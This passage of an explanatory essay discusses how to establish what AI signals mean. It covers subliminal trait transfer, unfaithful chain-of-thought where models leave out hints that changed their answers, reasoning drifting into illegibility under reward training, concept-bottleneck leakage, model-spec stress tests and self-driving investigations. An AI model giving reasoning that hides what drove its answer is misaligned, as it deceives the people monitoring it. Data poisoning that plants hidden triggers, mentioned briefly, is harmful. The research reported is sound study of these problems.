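| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model, which have different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

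The effect therefore does not require a shared origin, but it is much weaker without one. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation. The instruction about wolves slightly changes how often the teacher writes certain numbers, in ways that depend on chance details of its weights. A student that shares those details can reproduce the numbers by moving towards the same preference, while a different network would have other ways to produce them.

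In some models, much of the signal is just how often each number comes first in the teacher's replies. Tang and colleagues counted these frequencies, then built new lists by drawing numbers at random with the same frequencies. These lists still passed on 40% to 92% of the preference in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. Earlier researchers found that shuffling the teacher's numbers removed most of the effect in larger chat models, so the order of the numbers must matter more there.

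No experiment of this design shows that the student interprets a list of numbers as being about wolves. Ukachoke's definition might still allow the numbers to mean "wolf" to the student, because the student incorporates wolves into its later activity. But the numbers aren't in the student's input when it names its favourite animal. They changed its weights earlier, during training. In one of Skyrms's signalling games, feedback would have shaped the teacher's numbers to convey a preference, but there was no such feedback here.

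The student may also acquire something different from what the teacher had. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that training on the teacher's numbers can increase a related trait more than the teacher's own. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that earlier studies only used teachers that favoured the concept being tested, so they can't show whether the student acquired the preference or just the concept. A student that had only become more likely to mention wolves would also name them when asked for its favourite animal.

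### Right answers from the wrong working

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which often improves their answers. The obvious explanation is that the steps help the model as they would help a person reading them. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Semantics* with mazes, because a program can check every step.

They trained small networks from scratch to find a path through a grid of 30 by 30 squares. The written reasoning came from A\*, a standard search algorithm that explores squares in order of how promising they look. Suppose the start is at (1, 3) and the goal is at (2, 5). The algorithm might record the square (1, 4) as

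create 1 4 c1 c2.

This means the square is 1 step from the start and at least |1 − 2| + |4 − 5| = 2 steps from the goal. A later "close" line records that the algorithm has finished with the square. Each line is true or false of a particular maze, so the text has a definite meaning for anyone who knows the notation.

One network trained on 500,000 mazes with only their solutions. A second also had the correct working for each maze. A third had working from a different maze, so the steps could pass through walls in the maze they were paired with.

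| Training text | Correct paths, familiar type of maze | Correct paths, cave-like mazes | Valid working among correct answers, familiar type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions only | 10.0% | 0.1% | |
| Correct working and solutions | 79.9% | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| Another maze's working and solutions | 83.3% | 11.7% | 0% |

The third network wrote plausible lines of working that were wrong for the maze it was given, then usually gave a correct path. Further training that rewarded correct answers widened the gap between correct answers and valid working in some networks. In one that had learned from correct working on another type of maze, accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of its correct answers with valid working fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

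These results show that writing intermediate text can improve answers even if the text is false by its ordinary meaning, but they don't show how. The mismatched working probably didn't contain a private description of the maze, since the network had learned to imitate working unrelated to the maze it accompanied. But a network computes internal activations at every word it writes, and it could use these extra steps to work on the problem whatever the words are. When Valmeekam and colleagues mixed the two kinds of working in training, accuracy first fell and then recovered as the mismatched share grew. They take this to suggest that consistent text matters more than correct text.

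The experiment is weaker evidence about chatbots, because they learn from vast amounts of text in which the words before an answer usually bear on it. The researchers report broadly similar results from a pretrained model with 8 billion parameters, but acknowledge that its unknown earlier training makes those results harder to interpret. They object that people treat the text a model produces before its answer as a record of thought because it looks like English. *Position* (2025) sets out this objection at greater length. The researchers don't claim that such text can never have an interpretable meaning.

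### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Researchers call a model's written reasoning *faithful* if it reflects what led to the answer. One way to test this is to ask a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint presumably caused the change, and faithful reasoning would mention it.

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested models with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in these tests Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Young then gave 12 open models 498 questions with the same kinds of hint. They acknowledged the hints at rates ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted its rate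 better than its size did.

A second study, Young's *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), separates the reasoning from the final answer that a user would normally see. In 10,506 cases where the model chose the wrong answer that the hint suggested, it searched both the reasoning and the final answer for words connected with the hint, such as "professor" or "leaked".

| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
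|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the answers would therefore miss most of the references to hints. But a model can refer to a hint without admitting that it influenced the answer. It might write that it will ignore the professor, or use the word "pattern" for some other reason, and a keyword search would count both. Some models would also have chosen the same wrong answer without a hint, so they had no influence to admit.

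The choice of measure also changed which hints models seemed to mention least. When another language model judged the full reasoning, the professor's opinion was among the hints that models acknowledged least, at 53.9%. In the keyword search, only 2.4% of cases with that hint contained no reference to it. The exact rates are therefore less reliable than the general finding that models often leave out something that changed their answer.

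Planted hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning without them. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions, with a different argument each time. Models trained to reason at length did this less, but they were not entirely faithful.

If a text omits one cause of an answer, that doesn't show that the text had no effect on the answer. A doctor may leave a colleague's suggested diagnosis out of her notes and still have relied on every test result she wrote down. Hint studies test whether the text lists the causes of the answer. Testing whether the text is itself one of those causes requires a different experiment.

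### Words that drift during training

The mismatched working in the mazes came from training text the researchers chose. Training can also change how a model uses words without anyone intending it. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) collects examples from recent models. When the research organisation METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5, it found fragments such as "But forging above" and "Ear illusions" in the model's reasoning. A milder example is the sentence "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which an online translator for the style of Anthropic's models renders as "Only owners can merge".

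The method under suspicion is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards a model if its final answer is correct and ignores how it got there. The relabelling proof for Car C shows why this leaves the words free to change. Let x be the question, z the written reasoning and y the answer. The chance of a given answer is

P(y | x) = Σ P(z | x) P(y | x, z),

where the sum runs over every possible piece of reasoning. Now take any relabelling σ of these texts. Build a model that writes σ(z) wherever the old one wrote z, and that reads σ(z) as the old one read z. The terms of the sum are the same in a different order, so every answer has the same chance as before and the model earns the same reward. Its reasoning could use "stop" for "go" throughout. People who read it would be like someone who relies on Car C's original manual.

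Ordinary training on written examples doesn't allow this freedom, because it penalises a model for departing from the words in the examples. Sullivan and Koller prove more generally that training on examples puts a limit on *language drift*, whereas rewarding correct answers does not. They define language drift as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between human text and the model's, which measures how badly the model's probabilities would predict what people write.

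Their measure is not the same as illegibility, however. Suppose people end a sum with "the total is 16" half the time and "that makes 16" the other half. A model that uses the second phrase 99% of the time has drifted by

½ log₂(0.5/0.01) + ½ log₂(0.5/0.99) ≈ 2.3 bits.

If the model uses that phrase 99.99% of the time, the drift is about 5.6 bits. It grows without limit as the other phrase disappears, even though anyone could still read everything the model writes.

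This matters for their most worrying theorem, that any limit on drift also limits the reward a model can get. They infer that we may have to accept less readable reasoning to get more capable models, but the theorem alone doesn't show that good answers require obscure words. People sometimes give wrong answers, so by this measure a model that never made a mistake would be infinitely far from human language, even if it explained everything in plain English. DeepSeek's researchers did find some practical evidence of a tradeoff. Penalising a model for mixing English and Chinese in its reasoning made the reasoning easier to read but reduced the model's performance.

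To test legibility more directly, Sullivan and Koller trained three small models on school mathematics problems, using either written solutions or rewards. They then showed other models part of the reasoning, without the question, and asked them to guess the answer. Llama's and Gemma's reasoning was harder to follow when they had learned from rewards than when they had learned from written solutions. There was almost no difference for Qwen, which could already solve many of the problems before training. The researchers think drift arises mainly when a model has to discover something new.

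Separately trained copies of Llama and Gemma also became worse at following one another's reasoning after training with rewards, which suggests that each had developed its own habits. One Llama model, for instance, confused the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it. That might be a new use of words or bad arithmetic, and it is hard to tell which because the models solved fewer than a quarter of the problems. Written solutions also follow a regular format, which may make them easier to guess from.

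### When the words do guide the answer

Researchers can test whether a model uses what it has written by changing the text and letting the model continue. Suppose it has written that three notebooks at $4 cost $12 and that two pens at $2 cost $4. If somebody changes the 12 to 13 and the model then gives a total of $17, it has used the altered number. If it still answers $16, it must have got the answer some other way or detected the mistake.

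Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut short the reasoning of earlier Claude models, inserted mistakes into it and rephrased it. Young reports that they found the effect on the answer varied a great deal from task to task. Other researchers have used probes to show that a model may settle on an answer early and then go on writing. The same sentence could therefore influence the answer to one problem but, in another, be written after the model has settled on its answer.

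Even unreadable passages can help the model. Sullivan and Koller report that when Arun Jose removed the illegible parts of models' reasoning in a 2025 study, the models' accuracy fell considerably. As with the mazes, the text helped without making sense to people. The result doesn't show whether the strange words had acquired a new meaning or only gave the models more steps to compute.

Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI argued in 2025 that a model's written reasoning can be highly informative for people who monitor the model, even if it isn't a perfect record of what the model computes. METR took a similar view the same year. Young thinks the keyword results support this view, since the reasoning referred to the hint in 87.8% of cases, while the answers referred to it in only 32.8%. In safety-critical work, Valmeekam and colleagues would rather have an independent program check the solution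 than rely on the reasoning. Such a check works well for a maze, because a program can test whether a path reaches the goal. It helps less when a model recommends refusing Lucie's mortgage and the bank needs to know whether her income or her postcode led to the recommendation.

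## Specifying what a signal must mean

A bank that wants to know why a model refused Lucie's mortgage could write down what each of the system's signals must mean before anyone builds it. Engineers have long done this for programs that exchange data. But the loss of a spacecraft in 1999 shows that even a clear definition may not help if nobody checks that the program producing a signal and the program using it both follow the definition.

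### How NASA lost Mars Climate Orbiter

Mars Climate Orbiter was a weather satellite that cost $125 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mars Probe Lost Due to Simple Math Error*. On its way to Mars, it regularly fired small thrusters to slow the spinning wheels that controlled its orientation. As NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) explains, a program on the ground calculated the impulse (force multiplied by time) of each firing and wrote it to a file. Navigators at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) used this file to work out the spacecraft's path.

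The written interface specification required the impulse in newton-seconds. The navigation software read the numbers that way, but the first program wrote them in pound-force seconds. A pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so the navigators underestimated the effect of the firings by that factor. Suppose a firing delivered 10 pound-force seconds, or 44.5 newton-seconds. The file would contain the number 10, which the navigation software would read as 10 newton-seconds. The spacecraft's mass at launch was 629 kilograms, so its speed would change by

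44.5 / 629 ≈ 0.071 metres per second,

while the software would allow for only 10 / 629 ≈ 0.016.

The firings were also 10 to 14 times more frequent than the navigators had expected, because sunlight pushed unevenly on the spacecraft's lopsided solar array. Most of the thrust was at right angles to the line of sight from Earth, so the navigators could not measure it directly from the Doppler shift of the radio signal. Their last course correction aimed to bring the spacecraft within 226 km of Mars. An hour before arrival, they calculated that it might come as close as 110 km. It had to stay at least 80 km away to survive, and a later estimate using the correct impulses showed that it came within 57 km. The spacecraft either broke up in the atmosphere or flew on into an orbit around the Sun.

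The navigators and the programmers at Lockheed Martin Astronautics, which built the spacecraft, could each claim a meaning for the 10 in the file. The navigators could cite the intended semantics, since the specification required newton-seconds. They could also appeal to use, because their software treated the number as newton-seconds and could find the right path only if it was in that unit. The programmers could say that 10 was the correct impulse in the units their program used. Anyone who knew the unit could use the number to recover all the information the navigators needed.

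The specification determines which program was wrong, but converting the units in either one would have saved the spacecraft. If both teams had added a conversion without telling each other, the navigators would have overestimated the firings by a factor of 4.45. A specification therefore has to state which unit both teams should use, and somebody has to test the two programs together. NASA's investigators found no sign that anyone had properly tested the ground software from end to end.

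There were other chances to notice the mistake. The spacecraft's own software used the correct units and sent its calculated changes in velocity to Earth, but the navigators didn't know this until long after launch. Within a week of starting to use the files in April 1999, they saw that something was wrong with the modelling of the firings. They tried to resolve such discrepancies by email instead of through the formal reporting procedure. In JPL's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss*, the laboratory's director, Edward Stone, spoke of "our inability to recognize and correct this simple error". The investigators recommended an audit of all data passing between the two teams for the next Mars mission.

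### Networks that have to name their concepts

An auditor can find a wrong unit by reading a program's code, but a trained network has no line of code that states what a signal means. Some researchers therefore build the names into the network. Koh and colleagues introduced this design in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). One part of the network, g, turns an input x, such as a knee X-ray, into values for named concepts, such as "bone spurs". A second part, f, uses only these values to predict the answer, here the severity of arthritis. The full prediction is f(g(x)), with g as the producer and f as the consumer. If g misses a bone spur, a doctor can correct that value and let f predict again.

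Researchers can train the two parts separately, with f learning from the true concepts, or one after the other, with f learning from g's outputs. They can also train both together, rewarding correct concepts and correct answers. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested these methods on X-rays, using one concept unit at a time. Predictions from the true value of a single concept had an average error of 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the concept, while the jointly trained network had an error of 0.44 to 0.50. Its unit must have carried useful information beyond the concept it was named for, a problem called *leakage*.

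Joint training clearly rewards g for leaking, but Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found leakage without joint training. They trained g to recognise fours and fives, using handwritten digits that included neither. They then froze g and trained f to tell odd digits from even ones using g's two outputs. The true answer to both "is it a 4?" and "is it a 5?" was always no, so f should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

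The reason is that g gives a degree of confidence. It might give a nine a 3% chance of being a four, but a zero only a 0.1% chance. Both values amount to "no", but f can use the difference between them. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as a network's accuracy minus the best accuracy possible with the true concepts. In the digit experiment, this is 69 − 50 = 19 percentage points.

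Mahinpei and colleagues also gave a network two of the three concepts it needed. The answer was yes if at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but the network had named units for only the first two. They scored it by the chance that a random yes case ranks above a random no case, counting ties as half. With the true values of the two concepts, half the yes cases have both numbers positive and outrank every no case. The other half have one positive number, so they outrank half the no cases and tie with the rest. The best score is therefore

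½ × 1 + ½ × ¾ = 0.875.

The network scored 0.999, so its two units must have carried information about the third number. Adding a spare unit for the missing concept didn't reliably keep that information out of the other two.

### Remedies for leakage

One early remedy was to round each unit to yes or no. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), this brought accuracy back to about 50% on tasks where the concepts were uninformative. But rounding doesn't guarantee that a unit represents what it is named for. Suppose we train a car's camera module and planner together, and the module learns to set "red light" to 1 whenever a pedestrian is on the crossing. The car drives well, because it has to stop in either case. If an engineer then sees that the light is green and corrects the unit to 0, the car will drive at the pedestrian.

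In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) penalised extra information directly. During training, a small additional network predicts each unit's value from the true concept alone, and training penalises g when the unit departs from this prediction. To measure leakage, they calculated what share of the uncertainty about certain unnamed features the units removed, beyond what the true concepts revealed.

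| Images | Leakage, ordinary model | Leakage, strictest penalty | Task accuracy, ordinary model | Task accuracy, strictest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D, simple objects | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D, simple objects | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10, everyday objects | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB, birds | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2, animals | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

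The penalty eliminated the measured leakage for simple objects but hardly reduced it on CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell sharply on the first two datasets because the named concepts contained little information about the answer. The ordinary models had been almost perfect only because they used information outside the named concepts.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that we should often accept such information, since a list of concepts rarely covers everything a task requires. He tested a network with 22 named units for bird features and 500 unnamed ones. Its training added a penalty for wrong answers when all the named units were set to their true values. It identified 73.3% of the birds, compared with 47.6% for a network designed not to leak. The two networks recognised the named concepts about equally well.

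The penalty also affected how f used the named units. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five inputs with the largest weights in each of the two networks. With the penalty, an average of 4.3 of the five were the same, although the leaky network had 522 inputs. Without it, only 2.0 were the same.

This still doesn't make every correction safe. Suppose a network predicts whether a patient's two knees are in the same condition. It misses bone spurs in both knees but correctly predicts that they match. If a doctor corrects only the finding for the left knee, the network will wrongly predict that they differ. Espinosa Zarlenga's conditions for harmless leakage are, roughly, that the representation keeps all the useful information missing from the concepts and that each concept's information stays in its own unit. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based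 Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) prove that a network can come as close as we like to meeting these conditions and still give much worse answers after a correction. They therefore add a penalty for any increase in error as someone corrects the concepts one by one. Combined with Espinosa Zarlenga's penalty, it substantially reduced the harm from partial corrections while preserving accuracy.

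*Measuring What Matters* (2026) gives an example of why limiting what the named units carry isn't enough. One kind of network scored 0.0017 and 0.0000 on two measures of leakage, compared with 0.0523 and 0.0124 for an ordinary concept bottleneck model. It scored well because it predicted the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. This network would satisfy a specification that covered only the producer, but a doctor who relied on its named concepts would learn little about how it reached its answer.

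### Rules in ordinary language

Companies that build language models also write specifications in ordinary language for how a model should behave, and they use these in training. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for weaknesses in such rules by generating requests that bring two values into conflict. In one, a user wants a paragraph to use at a board meeting, promising a 50% saving from moving to the cloud, with no caveats.

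The researchers gave more than 300,000 of these scenarios to 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value. At least two models differed significantly in over 220,000 scenarios, and most of the models diverged widely in over 70,000. These numbers don't measure how often models disagree in everyday use, because the scenarios were designed to cause conflict. Models from different companies also had different rules to follow.

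Comparing models that share a specification is a better way to test it. Zhang and colleagues checked answers from five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification, using three models as judges. By majority vote, the judges found a problem with all five answers in 1.1% of randomly chosen scenarios, and in 5.1% of scenarios where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly.

The judges often disagreed too. Across 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% as breaking the rules or unclear, OpenAI's o3 flagged 35.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 36.5%. Each pair agreed on 68% to 77% of the answers, but some agreement would occur by chance. If Claude and o3 had flagged answers independently at these rates, they would have agreed

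0.481 × 0.355 + 0.519 × 0.645 ≈ 51%

of the time, compared with the actual 68%. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.42 for the three judges.

### Unclear rules and broken rules

One disagreement was over a home-school science curriculum that the model wrote for a parent who wanted evolution and climate change left out. o3 accepted the curriculum because it contained nothing false, while Claude objected that leaving out well-established theories made it inaccurate. The specification required accuracy but was ambiguous about whether an omission could break that rule. Adding a sentence about omissions could fix this.

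The Mars specification, by contrast, was clear about the unit, but the program didn't follow it, so more precise wording would not have helped. To find out whether the rule or the system is at fault, we can ask several informed people what the rule requires before they see what the system did. We should rewrite the rule if they disagree, and repair or retrain the system if they agree but it did something else.

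It isn't always obvious whether a model has broken a clear rule or faced rules that conflict. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. The specification required them to present views from across the spectrum of opinion, and it included an example in which the model should help a tobacco company without moralising. It also required them to be accurate. Someone who thinks the tobacco example settles the question will conclude that the models broke a clear rule, while someone who thinks accuracy comes first will say that the rules conflict. If they do conflict, better definitions may not be enough, and the specification's writers have to decide which rule takes priority.

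### A specification for the red-light state

The following specification applies these lessons to the state that passes from a car's camera module to its planner. It adds a third code, 2, so that the camera module can signal uncertainty. The error rates are only illustrative.

1. *Setting the state.* The camera module sets 1 if, and only if, it sees a red lamp that applies to the car's lane and direction, with or without amber. It sets 0 for a green lamp that applies to them, and 2 for anything else, including amber alone. Pedestrians, traffic and other features of the scene must not affect the code.
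2. *Required action.* On 1, the planner stops the car before the line and keeps it there. On 0, it may drive on if the junction is clear. On 2, it stops if it can do so safely.
3. *Exceptions.* If the emergency flag is up and local law allows it, the planner may edge across on 1 when nobody is in the way. The flag may go up only for an emergency vehicle or a police officer's instruction. The camera module must continue to set 1.
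4. *Tolerated errors.* The camera module may set 0 at no more than 1 in 100,000 red lamps, and 1 at no more than 1 in 1,000 green lamps. The planner may wrongly drive on for no more than 1 in 1,000,000 red codes. These limits apply separately at night, in rain and at unusually mounted signals.
5. *Authority.* The law where the car is driving decides what a lamp requires, and this document decides what the codes stand for. If the document is unclear, a named safety engineer decides and adds the decision to it. Until then, the car stops.
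6. *Rechecking.* Engineers test both modules, separately and together, after anyone retrains or replaces either one or moves the car to another country. They also check everything else that reads the state, including the dashboard and the logs.

The first clause rules out the "red light" state that also responds to pedestrians. The fourth allows more false reds than missed reds because an unnecessary stop is usually less dangerous. If 1 in 200,000 signals is upside down and the limit applies only to the overall average, a car could run every red light on upside-down signals and still pass. Separate limits prevent this if engineers include such signals in their tests. If they don't, the rewards in training may fit both "red" and "top lamp", and the car may have learned the wrong one.

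To be 95% confident that a module fails on no more than 1 in 100,000 red lamps, engineers would need to test it on about 300,000 of them without a single error. If the module fails at exactly that rate, the chance that it makes no mistakes on n red lamps is (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 300,000.

### Which of the five cars would pass

| Requirement | Car A | Car B | Car C | Car D, flag up | Car E |
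|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera module sets the right code | fails | passes | fails | passes | passes |
| Planner takes the right action, no exceptions allowed | passes | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Planner takes the right action, exceptions allowed | passes | fails | fails | passes | fails |

Cars B and E would have passed if we had specified only the camera module, and Car A would have passed if we had specified only the planner, but all three would have run red lights. Car D passes only because the specification includes an exception for emergencies.

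Car C fails both requirements even though it stops at red. It would pass a rule that covered only its behaviour, and such a rule would be reasonable if nobody ever replaced a part or read the car's logs. If a garage fitted a standard camera module, the new module would set the signal to 1 at a red light and Car C's planner would drive on. The safety engineer could have the codes swapped back in both modules, or approve Car C with a new manual and matching spare parts.

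The limits on errors would also exclude Cars A, B, C and E, but the first two clauses already do, so the limits are mainly useful for catching a car that usually follows the code but occasionally makes a mistake. The authority clause excludes no car by itself, but it prevents Car E's makers from defending it by the rules of its home country. Rechecking after retraining would catch a car like B or C if the retraining had produced it. It would miss a memory fault that reversed the planner's rule a month later, so the car would also need regular tests while in service. Car E was not retrained after it left its home country, which is why the sixth clause requires new tests when a car moves abroad.

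No clause can distinguish Car B from Car E, because they differ only in their history.

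## Finding out which meaning a system applies

Cars B and E differ only in their history, so an auditor has to find out how each came to have its rule. She can identify the other three sooner if she chooses her tests well.

### Testing the five cars

The table below assumes that the makers trained all five cars and that the faults in A and B arose afterwards. An ambulance is behind Car D in every driving test except the fifth.

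| Test | Car A | Car B | Car C | Car D | Car E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive up to a red lamp | goes | goes | stops | goes | goes |
| Drive up to a green lamp | goes | stops | goes | goes | stops |
| Log the state at red, then at green | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Set the state to 1, then to 0 | stops, goes | goes, stops | goes, stops | goes, goes | goes, stops |
| Repeat the red lamp without the ambulance | goes | goes | stops | stops | goes |
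| Look up what training rewarded at red | stopping | stopping | stopping | stopping | going |

Road tests at red lamps can't distinguish Cars A, B, D and E from one another, and tests at green lamps still can't distinguish B from E. Testing those two in Car E's home country wouldn't help, because both would drive without error there.

Car C shows the danger of starting with the manual. Its log contains a 0 at every red lamp, which means "green light" according to the manual. An auditor who trusts the manual will report a broken camera module, even though the car stopped correctly. If a mechanic then reverses the module's codes, the car will start running red lights. At a red lamp, Car C's log is identical to Car A's, although only one of these cars is safe.

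Setting the state by hand gives the same result for B, C and E, because their planners follow the same rule. The auditor also needs the log to see that this rule suits Car C's camera module but not Car B's. Together, the two tests also show her which module to repair. A car with an ordinary planner and a camera module that sends reversed codes would behave like Car B on the road, but its fault would be in the camera module instead of the planner.

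In a large network, the auditor first has to find the state, and several different explanations may fit the results of the same interventions. Filling in the last row of the table can also require more than the training recordings. If an engineer's stray minus sign had caused the loss to reward going at red, the recordings and their labels would still be correct. The auditor would also need to see the loss and, preferably, saved copies of the weights from different dates, which would show when Car B's rule reversed.

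### What 3,000 correct stops show

The calculation behind the specification's 300,000 error-free tests also works in reverse. If a car stops correctly at n red lamps in a row and the tests are independent, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate p comes from

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n.

After 3,000 correct stops, the bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. A fleet that meets a million red lamps a day could still run up to 1,000 of them. One failure among the 3,000 would raise the bound to about 0.16%.

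The calculation assumes that the tests are a random sample of the lamps the car will meet. An auditor who drives through the same junction 3,000 times on a sunny afternoon learns a lot about that junction but very little about any other. The calculation also assumes that the car stays the same. A software update can change how the car responds to a lamp, and the earlier stops are then evidence only about the old software.

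Even a perfectly random sample reveals little about rare conditions. Take again a car that responds to the position of the lit lamp, with 1 in 200,000 signals upside down. The chance that 3,000 random tests include no upside-down signal is

(1 − 1/200,000)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 98.5%.

The car will probably pass, and the bound of 0.1% will be correct, because the signals it misreads are rare. An auditor can test for this condition only if she thinks of it, and someone may have chosen it to be one she wouldn't think of. In 2017, researchers showed that a person who tampers with training data can make a sign classifier misread stop signs that have a small mark on them, while it still reads ordinary stop signs correctly.

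### Teslas that ran red lights

On 7 October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, began investigating Teslas that had broken traffic laws while using Full Self-Driving, which steers, brakes and accelerates under the driver's supervision. According to NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), about 2.88 million vehicles had the system. The agency knew of 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, with 23 injuries and no deaths. The violations included running red lights and driving into oncoming lanes. For red lights, NHTSA had 18 complaints, one media report and six crash reports, and people were hurt in four of the crashes.

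The complaints and the media report describe cars that did not stay stopped for the whole red light, did not stop fully, or did not detect or display the signal correctly. NHTSA counts all three kinds together. The third may involve a failure of perception, but the first two describe only what the car did. In at least some of the crashes, the car seems to have come to a complete stop before driving into the junction. It might have detected the red lamp at first and then mistaken another lane's green lamp for its own. Or it might have kept registering red while something else in its software released the brakes.

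Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action. This suggests that something about the junction contributed, perhaps the position of the lamps or a map error, but the agency did not identify a cause.

By 3 December 2025, NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and four media reports about traffic violations by Tesla cars. *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), the agency's letter to Tesla, asked for a timeline of each crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation. Each timeline had to show how the system classified the traffic signal, whether that classification was accurate, whether it conflicted with the map, what the car planned to do, and how the driver used the pedals and steering wheel. With these records, an auditor could begin to work out which explanation applies when a car enters a junction on red.

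| Signal as the system classified it | Planned response | Likely place of the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Go | Perception or the map, somewhat as in Car A |
| Red | Go | The planner's rule, as in Cars B and E, or an exception, as in Car D |
| Red | Stay stopped | The brakes, or a driver who pressed the accelerator |

The first column has the same weakness as a probe's reading, because the driving commands may not depend on the classification in the log. To check, Tesla's engineers would have to change the state behind the classification and see whether the plan changed. NHTSA also asked for Tesla's own tests and simulations, which might include such experiments.

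Tesla had until 19 January 2026 to respond. A timeline in Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* runs to October 2026 and lists the opening of this investigation but no later step. Neither the opening document nor the letter distinguishes misperception from a wrong rule.

In another investigation of Full Self-Driving, NHTSA has described a failure of perception. The investigation, which the agency upgraded to an engineering analysis in March 2026, concerns nine crashes in conditions such as glare and airborne dust. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes the agency's finding that the system had not detected common conditions that impaired its cameras, or had not warned the driver until just before the crash. The agency also found that the system had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.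 Here we don't need to know the planner's rule to see that something went wrong before the planning stage.

### Waymos that stopped for a school bus and then left

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals, and to remain stopped. On 17 October 2025, after media reports, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, began an evaluation of Waymo's driverless taxis (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). On 24 November, the agency's Office of Defects Investigation wrote to Waymo about 19 incidents documented by the school district in Austin, Texas. Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December.

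In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo gives an unusually specific account of the fault.

1. The car stops, or starts to stop, for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm.
2. The software classifies the car as possibly blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.
3. The car drives on to get out of the way, although the bus is still displaying its stop signals.

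Waymo had already programmed its cars to avoid blocking such vehicles. The trouble began with a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. Waymo linked the fault to 12 citations and knew of no collisions.

This resembles Car D with its emergency flag up when there is no ambulance. The Waymo car had treated the bus as a reason to stop. But it also misclassified itself as being in the way, and its rules wrongly gave that classification priority over the stop signals. Waymo changed the priorities so that staying put for a bus takes precedence over clearing the way. If Waymo had corrected only the prediction, the car could still have made the same move after the next false alarm.

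The explanation is Waymo's own, and the recall report contains no logs that would let an outsider check it. It also may not cover every case. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta* (2025) reports six incidents in Atlanta since May 2025, and any that happened before the August release must have had another cause.

Waymo finished installing the remedy on 17 November 2025, but its cars kept passing buses. The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin* describes a video from 19 December in which a car appears to slow down without fully stopping while an adult and a child cross in front of it. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that in late January 2026 the count was 23 in Austin and nine in Atlanta.

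For one of the later incidents, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, has published part of what happened between the car reaching a school bus and driving past it. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo that stopped for the bus in Austin on 12 January 2026. The software sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

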